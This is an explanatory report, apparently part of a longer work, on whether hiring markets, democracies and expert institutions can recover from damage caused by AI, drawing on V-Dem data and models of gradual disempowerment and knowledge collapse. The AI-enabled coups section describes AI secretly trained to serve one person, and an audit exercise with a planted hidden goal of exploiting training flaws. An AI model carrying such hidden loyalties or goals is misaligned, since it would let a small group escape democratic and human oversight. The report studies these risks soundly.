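Employers therefore faced overload just as cover letters became less useful for judging applicants. Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Applicants with better letters had also spent more time on them and were more likely to finish the job. By spring 2024, employers gave good letters much less weight, and the letters no longer predicted who would finish. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

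To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed the information employers got from the letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers lost out partly because they tended to charge more and employers now had little besides price to judge applicants by. Average wages fell by 5 per cent.

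These simulated results assume that letters became completely uninformative while nothing else changed. The real market shows less damage to employers, with workers completing jobs at 99 per cent of the earlier rate, although AI may have hidden some poor hiring by making weak programmers more productive. The simulation also found that employers lost almost nothing overall, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. If so, able workers bear most of the loss, and the employers who could repair the system have little reason to.

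Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform and found that employers relied more on applicants' work histories once cover letters became less informative. The shift was quick because the platform already displayed reviews and past jobs. Relying on work history shuts out newcomers, who have none. It may also fail to identify the best workers, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

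Interviews are more informative but too slow for small jobs. Talking to 63 applicants for 15 minutes each would take almost 16 hours, for a job that pays about $108. AI can now conduct the interviews too. In an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel found that applicants interviewed by an AI voice system received 12 per cent more job offers than those interviewed by people. Human recruiters made the decisions in both cases. This could work well until applicants use AI to answer questions during the call. An employer could then insist on meeting applicants in person, but on a global platform that would exclude nearly all of them.

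A fee would deal with the overload more simply. At $1 per application, someone who applies for five jobs would pay $5, and someone who has AI apply for 500 would pay $500. But it would not restore the information the letter used to carry, because weak and strong programmers would pay the same fee. It would also be harder to afford for applicants in poorer countries, and about four in ten workers on the platform after ChatGPT's release were in India or Pakistan.

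## How often democracies have recovered from breakdown

Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, too short a time to show whether a court or a hiring system recovers from the damage chatbots do. But democracies have broken down and recovered often enough since 1900 for political scientists to count the cases, although the recovery rate depends a good deal on how they count.

### How researchers code a decline

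Most of these counts use data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Thousands of experts rate things such as press freedom and the fairness of elections in each country, and V-Dem combines their ratings into an Electoral Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1.

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) sets out rules for identifying episodes from these scores. A decline begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or barely moves for five years. If a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the decline's end, the fall and rise count as a single episode, which the researchers later called a "U-turn". Five years gives most countries time to hold at least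 one election.

The paper counts democracy as restored if a country's final score is within 0.10 of its starting score. A country that falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and then climbs to 0.51 therefore counts as restored, although it has regained only 70 per cent of what it lost.

According to *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021), a democracy can be resilient at two stages, by avoiding a decline altogether or by stopping one before democracy breaks down. Breakdown means that the country no longer meets V-Dem's minimum standard for a democracy, which includes free and fair multiparty elections. Boese and colleagues found that democracies have been good at avoiding declines since 1900, but that their resilience has weakened substantially since the Cold War ended. A third stage comes after breakdown, when a country can make a U-turn and return to democracy.

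### Democracy at the end of 2025

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Democracy was declining in 44 countries and improving in 18. Of the 44 declining countries, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and democracy had since broken down in 15 of those.

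The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy, V-Dem's highest category, for the first time in more than 50 years. The score for Congress's checks on the president fell by a third in 2025. The scores for elections stayed roughly the same, which matters because elections have been one of the main ways democracies have recovered.

The global level of democracy is back to where it was in 1995 if every country counts equally, and to where it was in 1978 if countries are weighted by population. The population-weighted figure is lower largely because of declines in very large countries such as India.

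Some scholars are more optimistic. Levitsky and Way (2023), in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, point out that the vast majority of countries that became democratic between 1975 and 2000 have remained so, which they credit to economic development, urbanisation and the difficulty of sustaining authoritarian rule. Kaufman (2025) agrees that outright collapse has been limited, but adds that counts of collapses omit a much larger number of less severe declines. These views are compatible with V-Dem's figures, since a country can become much less democratic and still be a democracy.

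### How many declines turned around

Nord (2025) counts 198 declines in democracy between 1900 and 2023, of which 102, or 52 per cent, became U-turns, meaning the decline was reversed. *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, puts the share at 73 per cent for the last 30 years. About 90 per cent of all U-turns returned the country to its earlier level of democracy or above it.

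The recent figure is the less certain of the two because it excludes ongoing declines. In the 2024 version, 32 of the 46 declines that had finished since the mid-1990s, or 70 per cent, had turned around. Another 40 were unfinished. The share would drop to 37 per cent (32 of 86) if none of those turned around, and rise to 84 per cent if all did. Declines that reverse quickly also enter the count sooner than long ones, so the 70 per cent figure probably overstates how often recent declines turn around.

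The totals also include many countries that were never democracies, because an autocracy that becomes harsher and then relaxes again can count as a U-turn. Several of the recoveries in the 1940s happened because Allied armies drove out German occupiers, so they are poor evidence that a country's own institutions could have repaired the damage.

Of the 49 declines that began in democracies since 1994 and have a known outcome, 41 (84 per cent) ended in breakdown, according to a V-Dem Institute policy brief by Nord and Lindberg (2025). Democracy returned through a U-turn in 54 per cent of those breakdowns. At these rates, if 100 democracies began to decline, 16 would avoid breakdown, about 45 would break down and recover, and about 39 would remain autocracies. Democracies have done better at avoiding decline in the first place, as more than half have had none since 1994.

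### Whether recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, object that most of the recent recoveries were brief. They took the U-turns in V-Dem's data that ended in democracy and checked whether each country held its score for the next five years. Before 1994, 81.8 per cent did, compared with only 10.5 per cent after that. The later group consisted of two countries, Mali and Malawi, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

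The second percentage is slightly off. Bianchi and colleagues list 21 recoveries after 1994 and say five ended too recently to judge. Two of the remaining 16 would be 12.5 per cent, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The test is also strict, because a country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05, while V-Dem ignores any decline smaller than 0.10. It starts in the last year of improvement, when a recovery officially ends. That year may come just before a fall, so the test will find more failures than one that starts a little earlier. Both features make recent recoveries look worse than they were, but they don't explain why recoveries before 1994 did better, because most of those passed the same test.

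Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons for the change. Leaders who weaken democracy leave behind loyal judges and officials. The coalitions that defeat such leaders often include politicians who would like to keep the extra powers. Foreign governments now put less pressure on leaders to respect democratic rules.

Poland is an example of the first of these. The Law and Justice party, which took office in 2015, filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its supporters. After the party lost power in 2023, the Tribunal obstructed the new government's attempt to free public broadcasting from political control, and a president allied with the party could veto reforms. The new government could follow the rules and move slowly, or break them to remove the loyalists and weaken the rule of law it was trying to restore.

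In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema defeated an increasingly repressive president in 2021, and the country became a standard example of recovery. Nord, Altman and other V-Dem researchers now say it shows how fragile U-turns can be. By the end of 2025 Zambia had slipped just below the threshold for a democracy, though it still technically counted as a U-turn.

### Argentina's five turnarounds

Argentina's history shows how much a judgment about democratic recovery can depend on the end date the researcher chooses. The scores in the table come from Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues.

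| Years | Lowest score | Final score | Final score compared with the start | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–33 | 0.11 | 0.28 | More than 0.10 lower | A decade of autocracy, then coups in 1943 |
| 1943–48 | 0.10 | 0.40 | More than 0.10 higher | A new decline from 1950 and a coup in 1955 |
| 1950–60 | 0.14 | 0.48 | Within 0.10 | A coup in 1962 |
| 1962–64 | 0.27 | 0.51 | Within 0.10 | A coup in 1966 |
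| 1966–74 | 0.10 | 0.57 | Within 0.10 | A coup in 1976 |

A count ending in 1974 would include four recoveries from five breakdowns, the last of them to the highest score in the table. But the army seized power again in 1976, as it had two years after each of the previous two recoveries, so all three failed the five-year test.

The most repressive of these dictatorships lasted from 1976 to 1983. Argentina has held competitive elections ever since, although V-Dem has recorded a new decline in democracy since 2023. This return to democracy has been by far the most durable, but it does not count as a U-turn because six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the improvement, and the rule allows at most five.

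The same rule means that Ghana and Chile do not count as U-turns, although V-Dem classes both as democracies today. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings took power in a coup on 31 December 1981, and the country did not start to democratise until 1992. Chile's elected government fell in 1973, and General Pinochet ruled until 1990. A decline that does not turn around within five years is therefore not necessarily permanent.

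### What past recoveries relied on

Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* summarises a study of eight recent recoveries, including those in Ecuador, Moldova and South Korea. Five factors seem to have helped: limits on executive power, mass mobilisation, a change of government, an opposition united with civil society, and support from abroad. The list comes only from successes, so it doesn't show how often the same factors were present where democracy failed to return.

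Most accounts of democratic recovery mention courts and elections. Nord and Lindberg describe an independent judiciary as key because judges can block the changes a leader needs to stay in power. They also report that protecting elections played a part in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Even an unfair election can help. Zambia's opposition won in 2021, although the government had restricted free speech and assembly, because the contest was still real enough for a large majority to prevail.

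Protest has a more mixed record. Large, sustained and united protests have helped reverse many declines, according to Nord and Lindberg, but some have led governments to repress the opposition harder. Attempts to remove a leader by irregular means, such as a coup, are the most likely to end in breakdown.

Strikes and disobedient officials have sometimes stopped a takeover within days. On 13 March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Trade unions called a general strike, which cut off transport and power in the capital. Senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's instructions, the central bank would not give him money, and he gave up after four days.

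The same episode shows that disobedience by soldiers can endanger democracy as well as protect it. Army commanders had refused to send troops against the rebels, and the elected government had to flee. The European Democracy Hub accordingly emphasizes a professional military that upholds the rule of law, alongside independent courts and a broad opposition coalition. Soldiers protect democracy by refusing unlawful orders and obeying lawful ones, which is a lot to ask of a junior officer in a crisis.

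The length of the decline also matters. In successful cases, the decline typically stopped and reversed within about four to six years of starting. Nord and Lindberg found no democracy, except possibly Bolivia, that had broken down and regained its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years. Time spent under the resulting dictatorship doesn't count toward those ten years. Chile's democracy, for example, collapsed quickly, and its parties and much of its legal tradition outlasted Pinochet. A leader who spends a decade replacing judges, editors and election officials one by one may leave less to rebuild from.

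### South Korea and Türkiye

South Korea recovered quickly. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Citizens gathered outside, and 190 members of parliament got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within about six hours of declaring it. Parliament impeached him on 14 December, the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025, and voters elected a successor on 3 June. In its judgment, the court gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

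Democracy in South Korea did not break down, so this was a success at the second stage. V-Dem still classed the country as a liberal democracy at the end of 2025. The court had also removed a president in 2017, so judges, politicians and the public had a recent example to follow.

Türkiye has not recovered. In July 2016 part of its army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and failed. The government then dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors and more than 100,000 other public employees. In April 2017 voters narrowly approved a constitution that gave the president much greater powers. Opposition candidates could still win local elections. Ekrem İmamoğlu was elected mayor of Istanbul in 2019, and won again after the authorities annulled his first victory. The police arrested him in March 2025, as he was about to become his party's candidate for president. V-Dem considers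 Türkiye's decline finished because the country has become a stable autocracy.

The comparison is imperfect because Yoon tried to take control in one night, while Erdoğan had already governed for 13 years by the time of the coup attempt. But the countries' courts also differed greatly. South Korean judges were still independent enough to remove a president and could expect the police to enforce their ruling. In Türkiye, the government replaced many of the people who might have stopped it. Türkiye may yet recover, as Chile did, but it would first have to rebuild much of its judiciary.

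### Rulers who needed people

In each of these cases, the ruler depended on many people. Kapp could not run Germany without clerks, railway workers and bankers. Yoon could not close parliament without soldiers willing to drag its members out. Even rulers who won, such as Pinochet, needed an army to obey them and workers to keep the economy going, which gave soldiers and workers some power to bargain or resist.

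The courts and elections that helped democracies recover depended on the cooperation of officials, police and soldiers. A court's ruling has no force unless officials carry it out, and a president who loses an election can stay in office if the police and the army still take his orders.

The 52 per cent recovery rate, like any other rate from the last century, comes from countries where enough people could halt the government by refusing to work. None of those governments could collect taxes, run ministries and suppress protests with only a handful of loyal people, which some theorists think AI could make possible.

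## Theories of damage that cannot be undone

No government has yet replaced its clerks, soldiers and taxpayers with AI, so nobody can count how often institutions recover from that. Theorists instead start from premises about what keeps an institution working and reason about what would happen if AI removed it. Their conclusions go well beyond what researchers have measured, but each one depends on several premises all being true, and researchers can already check some of them.

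### How a temporary cause can do permanent harm

Damage can outlast its cause when the people who do the repairs also train and protect their successors. Take a country's capacity to oversee its government, which consists of judges, auditors, inspectors and journalists who are independent and know their jobs. Let x be that capacity, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the most the country could support), and suppose that it changes each year at the rate

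x × [r·x(1 − x) − d].

Here d is the share of overseers who leave each year because they retire, lose their jobs or are replaced by AI. The term r·x(1 − x) is the rate at which existing overseers bring in new ones, and r sets how fast they can recruit. Recruitment is slow when x is near 0, because few experienced people remain to train newcomers or defend their posts, and when x is near 1, because few posts are empty.

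With r at 1 and d at 0.16, recruitment matches departures at two levels of capacity, 0.8 and 0.2. Capacity normally stays at 0.8, and 0.2 is a tipping point. If a crisis cuts capacity to 0.3, the recruitment rate is 0.21, above the departure rate of 0.16, so capacity climbs back towards 0.8, reaching 0.7 in about 11 years. If the crisis cuts capacity to 0.15, the recruitment rate is only about 0.13, and capacity keeps falling towards zero even though the crisis is over.

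Now suppose that a government replaces many of its inspectors with AI, which raises the departure rate to 0.30, and later abandons the policy. If the policy lasts 15 years, capacity falls to about 0.3 and then recovers. If it lasts 20 years, capacity falls to about 0.16 and never recovers. People could easily miss the decline, because capacity doesn't drop suddenly as it passes 0.2, and even after the policy ends, it shrinks by less than half a percentage point a year at first.

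The product x(1 − x) is never more than 0.25, so if d stays above a quarter of r, departures exceed recruitment at every level and the healthy state disappears.

These numbers are invented, and the equation leaves out help from elsewhere. If universities, retired judges or foreign experts added 0.01 to capacity every year, however low it had fallen, capacity would recover from any loss, although a country starting from zero would need about 40 years to get back above 0.2. Anyone who predicts permanent damage therefore has to explain why nobody could provide even this much help.

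### When states and companies no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without a coup or a hostile AI. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, it says, but nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

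Kulveit and colleagues think governments' dependence on their citizens may matter more than voting, although people rarely notice it because it has always been there. They argue that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can become less responsive to them.

The next premise is that AI could replace people in most kinds of work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs, but a system that matched people at nearly all mental work would leave them few other jobs to move to. If people's work provided 80 per cent of a government's revenue, a strike by half of all workers would cost the government 40 per cent of its income. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and people's work provided only 10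 per cent, the same strike would cost 5 per cent.

Kulveit and colleagues also assume that competition makes this change hard to resist, so it could happen without anyone intending the result. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the change.

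At first, people might lose only relative influence, while their incomes kept rising. Later they might struggle to afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

The obvious objection to these theories is that voters and courts would act long before the damage became irreversible. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such theories include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that limits it. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how often people have fought over new technology.

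Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that using one institution to control another can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people will have money but will depend on the government for it. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against the rules meant to control them.

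This reply shows how a remedy could fail, but not that every remedy would. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A country that secures its courts, elections and public finances before AI companies provide most of its revenue might also stay democratic. Voters would have a strong reason to act if wages collapsed while they still had power. They would have much less reason to act if their incomes rose while their influence declined, so that outcome may be harder to prevent.

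The claim that dependence on AI leads to permanent loss also needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions may keep the right to reverse them and may have other systems or staff to turn to. A ministry that uses AI to process tax returns has lost little if it can still change the rules and replace the supplier.

Kulveit and colleagues propose methods for tracking whether people are losing influence. The table adapts some of these methods and adds a measure of tax revenue.

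| Premise | Possible measure | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stop needing workers | Labour's share of national income | About 60% in the United States for over a century |
| Governments stop needing taxpayers | Share of revenue from wages and household spending | Still most of the revenue in rich countries |
| Governments stop needing officials and soldiers | Number of people it takes to run a ministry or an army unit | No known state can do without them |
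| People stop making the main decisions | Share of large business decisions that AI makes without supervision | No regular statistics |

The labour figure comes from Kulveit and colleagues. Some other measures show labour's share falling since about 2000, long before chatbots, and a fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. So far the evidence is much stronger for their account of why governments need people than for their forecast that this need will disappear.

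### Seizing power with obedient machines

People could also lose control quickly, as the result of someone's plan. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that people seizing power have needed many others to cooperate, as Kapp discovered in Berlin in 1920. AI might do the work of those others and obey whoever controls it.

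Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a small group could gain that control. The head of a state or company might openly deploy AI systems that obey them personally. Someone might secretly train a system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. Or one group might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or cyberattacks.

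The effect on a coup's chances could be large. Suppose that a plot needs 20 officials, any of whom could stop it, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 cooperate is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent.

If a plan needs 20 officials and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI takes over 18 of the jobs, only two people could still refuse, and the chance rises to 0.9², or 81 per cent. Real officials watch one another, so their choices are not independent. If they tend to obey or refuse together, the chance that all 20 cooperate is higher than 12 per cent, and a large group is a weaker safeguard than if its members chose independently.

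Like soldiers, civil servants can resist an unlawful order. They can delay it, ask for it in writing, tell a journalist or resign. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may find AI attractive partly because it would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. A leader with an AI-run bureaucracy could stop opponents' pensions or cancel their business licences within hours, without needing any official to cooperate.

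The same bureaucracy could also make damage easier to undo. Poland's new government struggled with officials its predecessor had left behind, but a newly elected government could give an AI-run ministry new instructions on its first day. This helps only if the country still holds real elections and the losers hand over control. An AI-run bureaucracy therefore makes it matter more who leads the government and whether power changes hands peacefully.

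Rival powers may prevent such a seizure of power. Several companies in the United States and China build advanced AI, and Breeden estimates that freely available models may be only months behind the best closed ones. If so, a group relying on a technical lead would have to act quickly or stop others from catching up. Courts, parliaments and regional governments could also use their own AI to check what a national leader's systems were doing.

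This objection works better against a single company or faction than against an established government. Rivalry between the United States and China does little to protect the citizens of either country from their own leaders. A government that already controls the army and can restrict computing equipment needs better AI than its domestic opponents, but not better AI than the rest of the world.

AI could also strengthen citizens by helping them contest official decisions, search public accounts for corruption and organise opposition. If developers built their systems to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse, whereas some soldiers might obey. But whoever can change the system's instructions can remove that safeguard from every copy at once. Company policy alone is not reliable protection either, as the changing safeguards against election fakes showed in 2026.

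Researchers can already test parts of this argument. They can ask an AI system to help plan an illegal takeover and record whether it refuses, although a refusal in a test doesn't show what a specially trained military version would do. They can also plant a secret goal in a system and see whether auditors find it. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, three of four teams found such a goal. The fourth team, like ordinary outsiders, had no access to the system's internal workings or training data. The hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the system's training, so the exercise did not directly test whether auditors could detect loyalty to a person.

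It is harder to test whether AI could replace most of the people needed to take or keep power. Autonomous drones still depend on mechanics, fuel and ammunition, and ministries still need people to run their computers and deal with unusual cases. No known government has taken or kept power mainly by replacing disobedient staff with AI. However, a small group might only need to replace the people most likely to refuse orders.

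### Damage from ordinary use

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that everyday use of AI could cause institutions such as the courts, universities and a free press to decay, even if nobody tried to seize power. In their view, AI wears down expertise, cuts deliberation short and isolates people from one another. Institutions need expertise, deliberation and contact between people to adapt, because people learn a job, challenge bad practice and build trust by working together.

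A junior lawyer who asks a chatbot to explain a precedent, instead of asking a senior colleague, may get a good answer in seconds. But the colleague doesn't find out what the lawyer misunderstands, and the lawyer doesn't learn when the colleague would ignore the usual rule. One such conversation hardly matters, but after ten years of them, the firm might have nobody who could reliably tell when the chatbot was wrong.

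The weak point in Hartzog and Silbey's argument is the claim that this damage follows from how AI works. In the Turkish school trial, a chatbot that gave direct answers reduced learning, while one that gave hints had almost no such effect, so harm can depend heavily on design. Ordinary use can also help people take part in an institution, as when a chatbot helps a tenant answer an eviction notice. Hartzog and Silbey identify a plausible way for institutions to lose the capacity for repair, but whether that loss outweighs the gains has to be measured for each institution.

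Employers could start now by asking staff to do some tasks without AI and recording whether their performance declines over several years. They could also track how often junior staff consult experienced colleagues. The school and university trials offer some evidence about individual learning, but little about whether a whole profession can still correct its own mistakes.

### A model of knowledge collapse

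*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) develops the worry about lost expertise into a mathematical model of a whole society. People in the model make decisions that require both shared general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and specific knowledge of one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms.

The economists assume that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, and that effort produces both. A programmer who works out the cause of a rare bug fixes their own software and may publish the solution for others. Most of the benefit from publishing goes to other people, so the programmer ignores it when deciding how hard to work. AI supplies only specific knowledge, so people gain less from working things out themselves. They then work less and add less to general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes.

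Let X measure how precise general knowledge is. In the next period it becomes

1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (X + new learning)],

where Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Suppose that X is 2 and Σ² is 0.25. New learning of 2 keeps X at exactly 2. If AI leads people to halve their learning to 1, X falls to about 1.7. Specific knowledge is now less useful, because people have less general knowledge to combine it with, so they have even less reason to study.

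This becomes a trap if the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent, is above 4. When little general knowledge remains, cutting it to a quarter halves the reward for effort, and maintaining what is left takes only a sixteenth of the effort it took before. If people were previously making just enough effort and their elasticity is 3, their effort falls to an eighth of its earlier level, which is more than they now need. If their elasticity is 5, their effort falls to one thirty-second, which is too little, and knowledge keeps falling.

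Above an elasticity of 4, the model behaves like the oversight example. As long as AI is not too accurate, general knowledge can settle at a high level or fall to zero, with a tipping point in between. More accurate AI raises that tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy knowledge can no longer settle at the high level. Below an elasticity of 4 there is no tipping point, although more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge.

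Welfare therefore rises with AI accuracy at first and then falls. This result applies to a particular kind of AI under particular assumptions, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) rightly criticises popular accounts that treated it as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

They also point out that nobody has measured the elasticity. An elasticity of four would be a very strong response, since economists' estimates of how much working hours respond to pay are usually below 1, although effort spent on learning may respond more. Doctors and lawyers also have to train and can lose their licences, which should keep their effort from falling as much. In the Chinese county, pupils who used AI spent about 30 per cent less time on each assignment, but this doesn't give an elasticity because nobody measured how much the reward for effort had fallen.

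An extension of the model makes collapse somewhat easier. If each 1% drop in people's effort cuts their contributions to shared knowledge by 2%, the critical elasticity falls from 4 to 2. This could happen if programmers who work slightly less on a problem stop publishing their solutions altogether.

The assumption that specific advice is useless without general knowledge is also questionable. A patient can benefit from the right pill without understanding pharmacology. If AI combines general and specific knowledge to give a complete, correct instruction, the user may need to know very little. Someone would still have to notice when the instruction was wrong, so the assumption applies better to the people who check AI than to everyone who uses it.

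AI may also create general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use. In Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis, if AI adds even a little general knowledge of its own, a low but positive level of knowledge replaces the zero state, much as outside help removed the trap in the oversight example. More accurate advice still discourages human effort, so society could end up with less knowledge than before. AI can add knowledge most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in games and mathematical proofs, and much less easily where checking is slow.

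Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model contains only identical groups of people who each choose their effort once, with no overlap between generations. In a real profession, older members who learned before AI can teach younger ones. This could change whether knowledge recovers, but only while enough of those older members are alive and someone wants to learn from them.

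### Whether lost knowledge could be rebuilt

The model does include one form of deliberate repair. A regulator could suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt general knowledge, and then allow it again with a permanent limit on its accuracy. The suspension works only if knowledge is still above the tipping point that would apply without AI. That tipping point is lower than the one with AI, so a society heading for collapse can still recover if it suspends AI advice in time.

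Limiting accuracy would be difficult. Kallel and El Louadi note that no company wants to make its product worse, and that countries competing over AI would find it hard to agree on a limit or check that others were keeping to it. A limit would also raise an ethical problem, since a less accurate medical system would give some patients worse advice today to protect knowledge that others may need later.

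Sharing knowledge more effectively would be a better remedy. In the model, it always increases welfare and makes collapse less likely, because each person's discoveries reach more people. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds in a separate model that replacing specialised local AI systems for collecting people's knowledge with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one area. A hospital network might therefore benefit from keeping a system trained on its own field, even if a general one is cheaper.

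The best evidence so far comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite signs that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

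These findings support the premise that AI reduces public sharing, but they do not show that total knowledge has fallen. Programmers may solve the same problems in private chats or company documents. They might also use the time they save to work on harder problems and publish those solutions instead. Researchers could test this by following teams that adopt AI at different times and counting the solutions and documentation they share and the people who stop contributing.

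Kallel and El Louadi propose testing the theory's most distinctive prediction, that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped adding to general knowledge. Nobody has yet shown such a decline across a whole society, but four years is a short time for a profession's knowledge to go out of date.

### Many shocks in a row

A series of harms may also add up to a permanent loss, even if people could repair each one on its own. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk. According to Jedlička's summary, she describes a "perfect storm" of manipulation, security threats, surveillance, declining trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together these weaken society until one more event causes an irreversible collapse.

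The argument has three premises besides the claim that AI will cause many harms. Each harm must leave people less able to repair later ones. New harms must arrive before people have fully repaired the old ones. Harm to one institution must also spread to others, as when a cyberattack on banks stops a government from paying its staff.

In the oversight example, the outcome depends heavily on the time between shocks. Suppose capacity starts at its healthy level of 0.8 and each shock reduces it by 0.3. If shocks come ten years apart, capacity falls to 0.5, recovers almost completely and then falls to about 0.5 again, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. If they come two years apart, the result is very different.

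| Event | Capacity just after the shock | Capacity two years later |
|---|---|---|
| First shock | 0.50 | About 0.60 |
| Second shock | About 0.30 | About 0.33 |
| Third shock | About 0.03 | Still falling |

No single shock in this example is worse than the others. An investigator who looked only at the third might blame it for the whole collapse, although the country could have survived it easily after a few quiet years.

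*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats this kind of loss as unintentional and caused by many AI systems, without one decisive event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen as AI spreads through society, including by making sure that people can still meet their basic needs. Testing one AI system before release could miss the danger, because the system might be harmful only in combination with others.

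The strongest reason to doubt Kasirzadeh's argument is that people often strengthen institutions after shocks. The British bond market, for example, coped better in 2026 partly because of reforms that followed the 2022 crisis. In the oversight example, a reform that halved the damage from each later shock could prevent the collapse. The argument holds only if shocks weaken institutions faster than such reforms strengthen them, and nobody has shown that AI is weakening them that quickly.

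Opposition to AI can cause damage as well as prevent it. Jedlička suggests that the most serious disruption could come from conflict over what people expect AI to do, perhaps before AI can do it. A government that feared losing a race for AI might suspend normal oversight, and citizens who feared losing their jobs might support a leader who promised to ignore the courts. Either response could damage institutions even if the forecast behind it turned out to be wrong.

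One way to test for accumulating damage is to time how long an institution takes to recover from small shocks. Ecologists treat slower recovery as a possible warning of a tipping point, and the oversight equation shows why. At a departure rate of 0.16, capacity regains half of a small loss in about a year and a half. At 0.24, just below the rate at which the healthy level disappears, this takes nearly six years. Capacity itself falls only from 0.8 to 0.6 between those two rates, so recovery time gives a much clearer warning than capacity does.

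This test needs many comparable shocks, and slower recovery can have ordinary causes such as a budget cut. Presidential elections happen too rarely to provide enough. Courts could record how long they take to clear a sudden rise in filings, and banks could record how long they take to restore a failed service. They would need to start before AI had changed the work much, so that they had a normal recovery time for comparison.

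## Whether institutions can adapt in time

Reforms made after one shock can soften the next, as they did in Britain's bond market. Similar reforms could prevent much of the damage that AI might do to other institutions, if they come soon enough. Whether they do depends on how fast AI spreads and how fast institutions can change. Some harms are so hard to undo that institutions should not wait for them to happen before reforming.

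### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Companies can act on the first two steps by training a model to refuse certain requests or limiting who can use it. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and deals with the last three steps. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or riskier for the user, defence makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

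Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper, because governments cannot watch every developer. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing than GPT-3 had.

One of their examples is election manipulation. The dangerous use is making fake recordings or news stories, and the initial harm is that voters believe them. The wider damage is a result that doesn't reflect what voters want, or a public that no longer trusts the count. To avoid the dangerous use, they suggest criminal penalties and requiring people to prove they are human before opening a social media account. Defences could include public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI content and digital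 records of where a photograph came from. The remedies are open investigations and, in extreme cases, a new election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have held.

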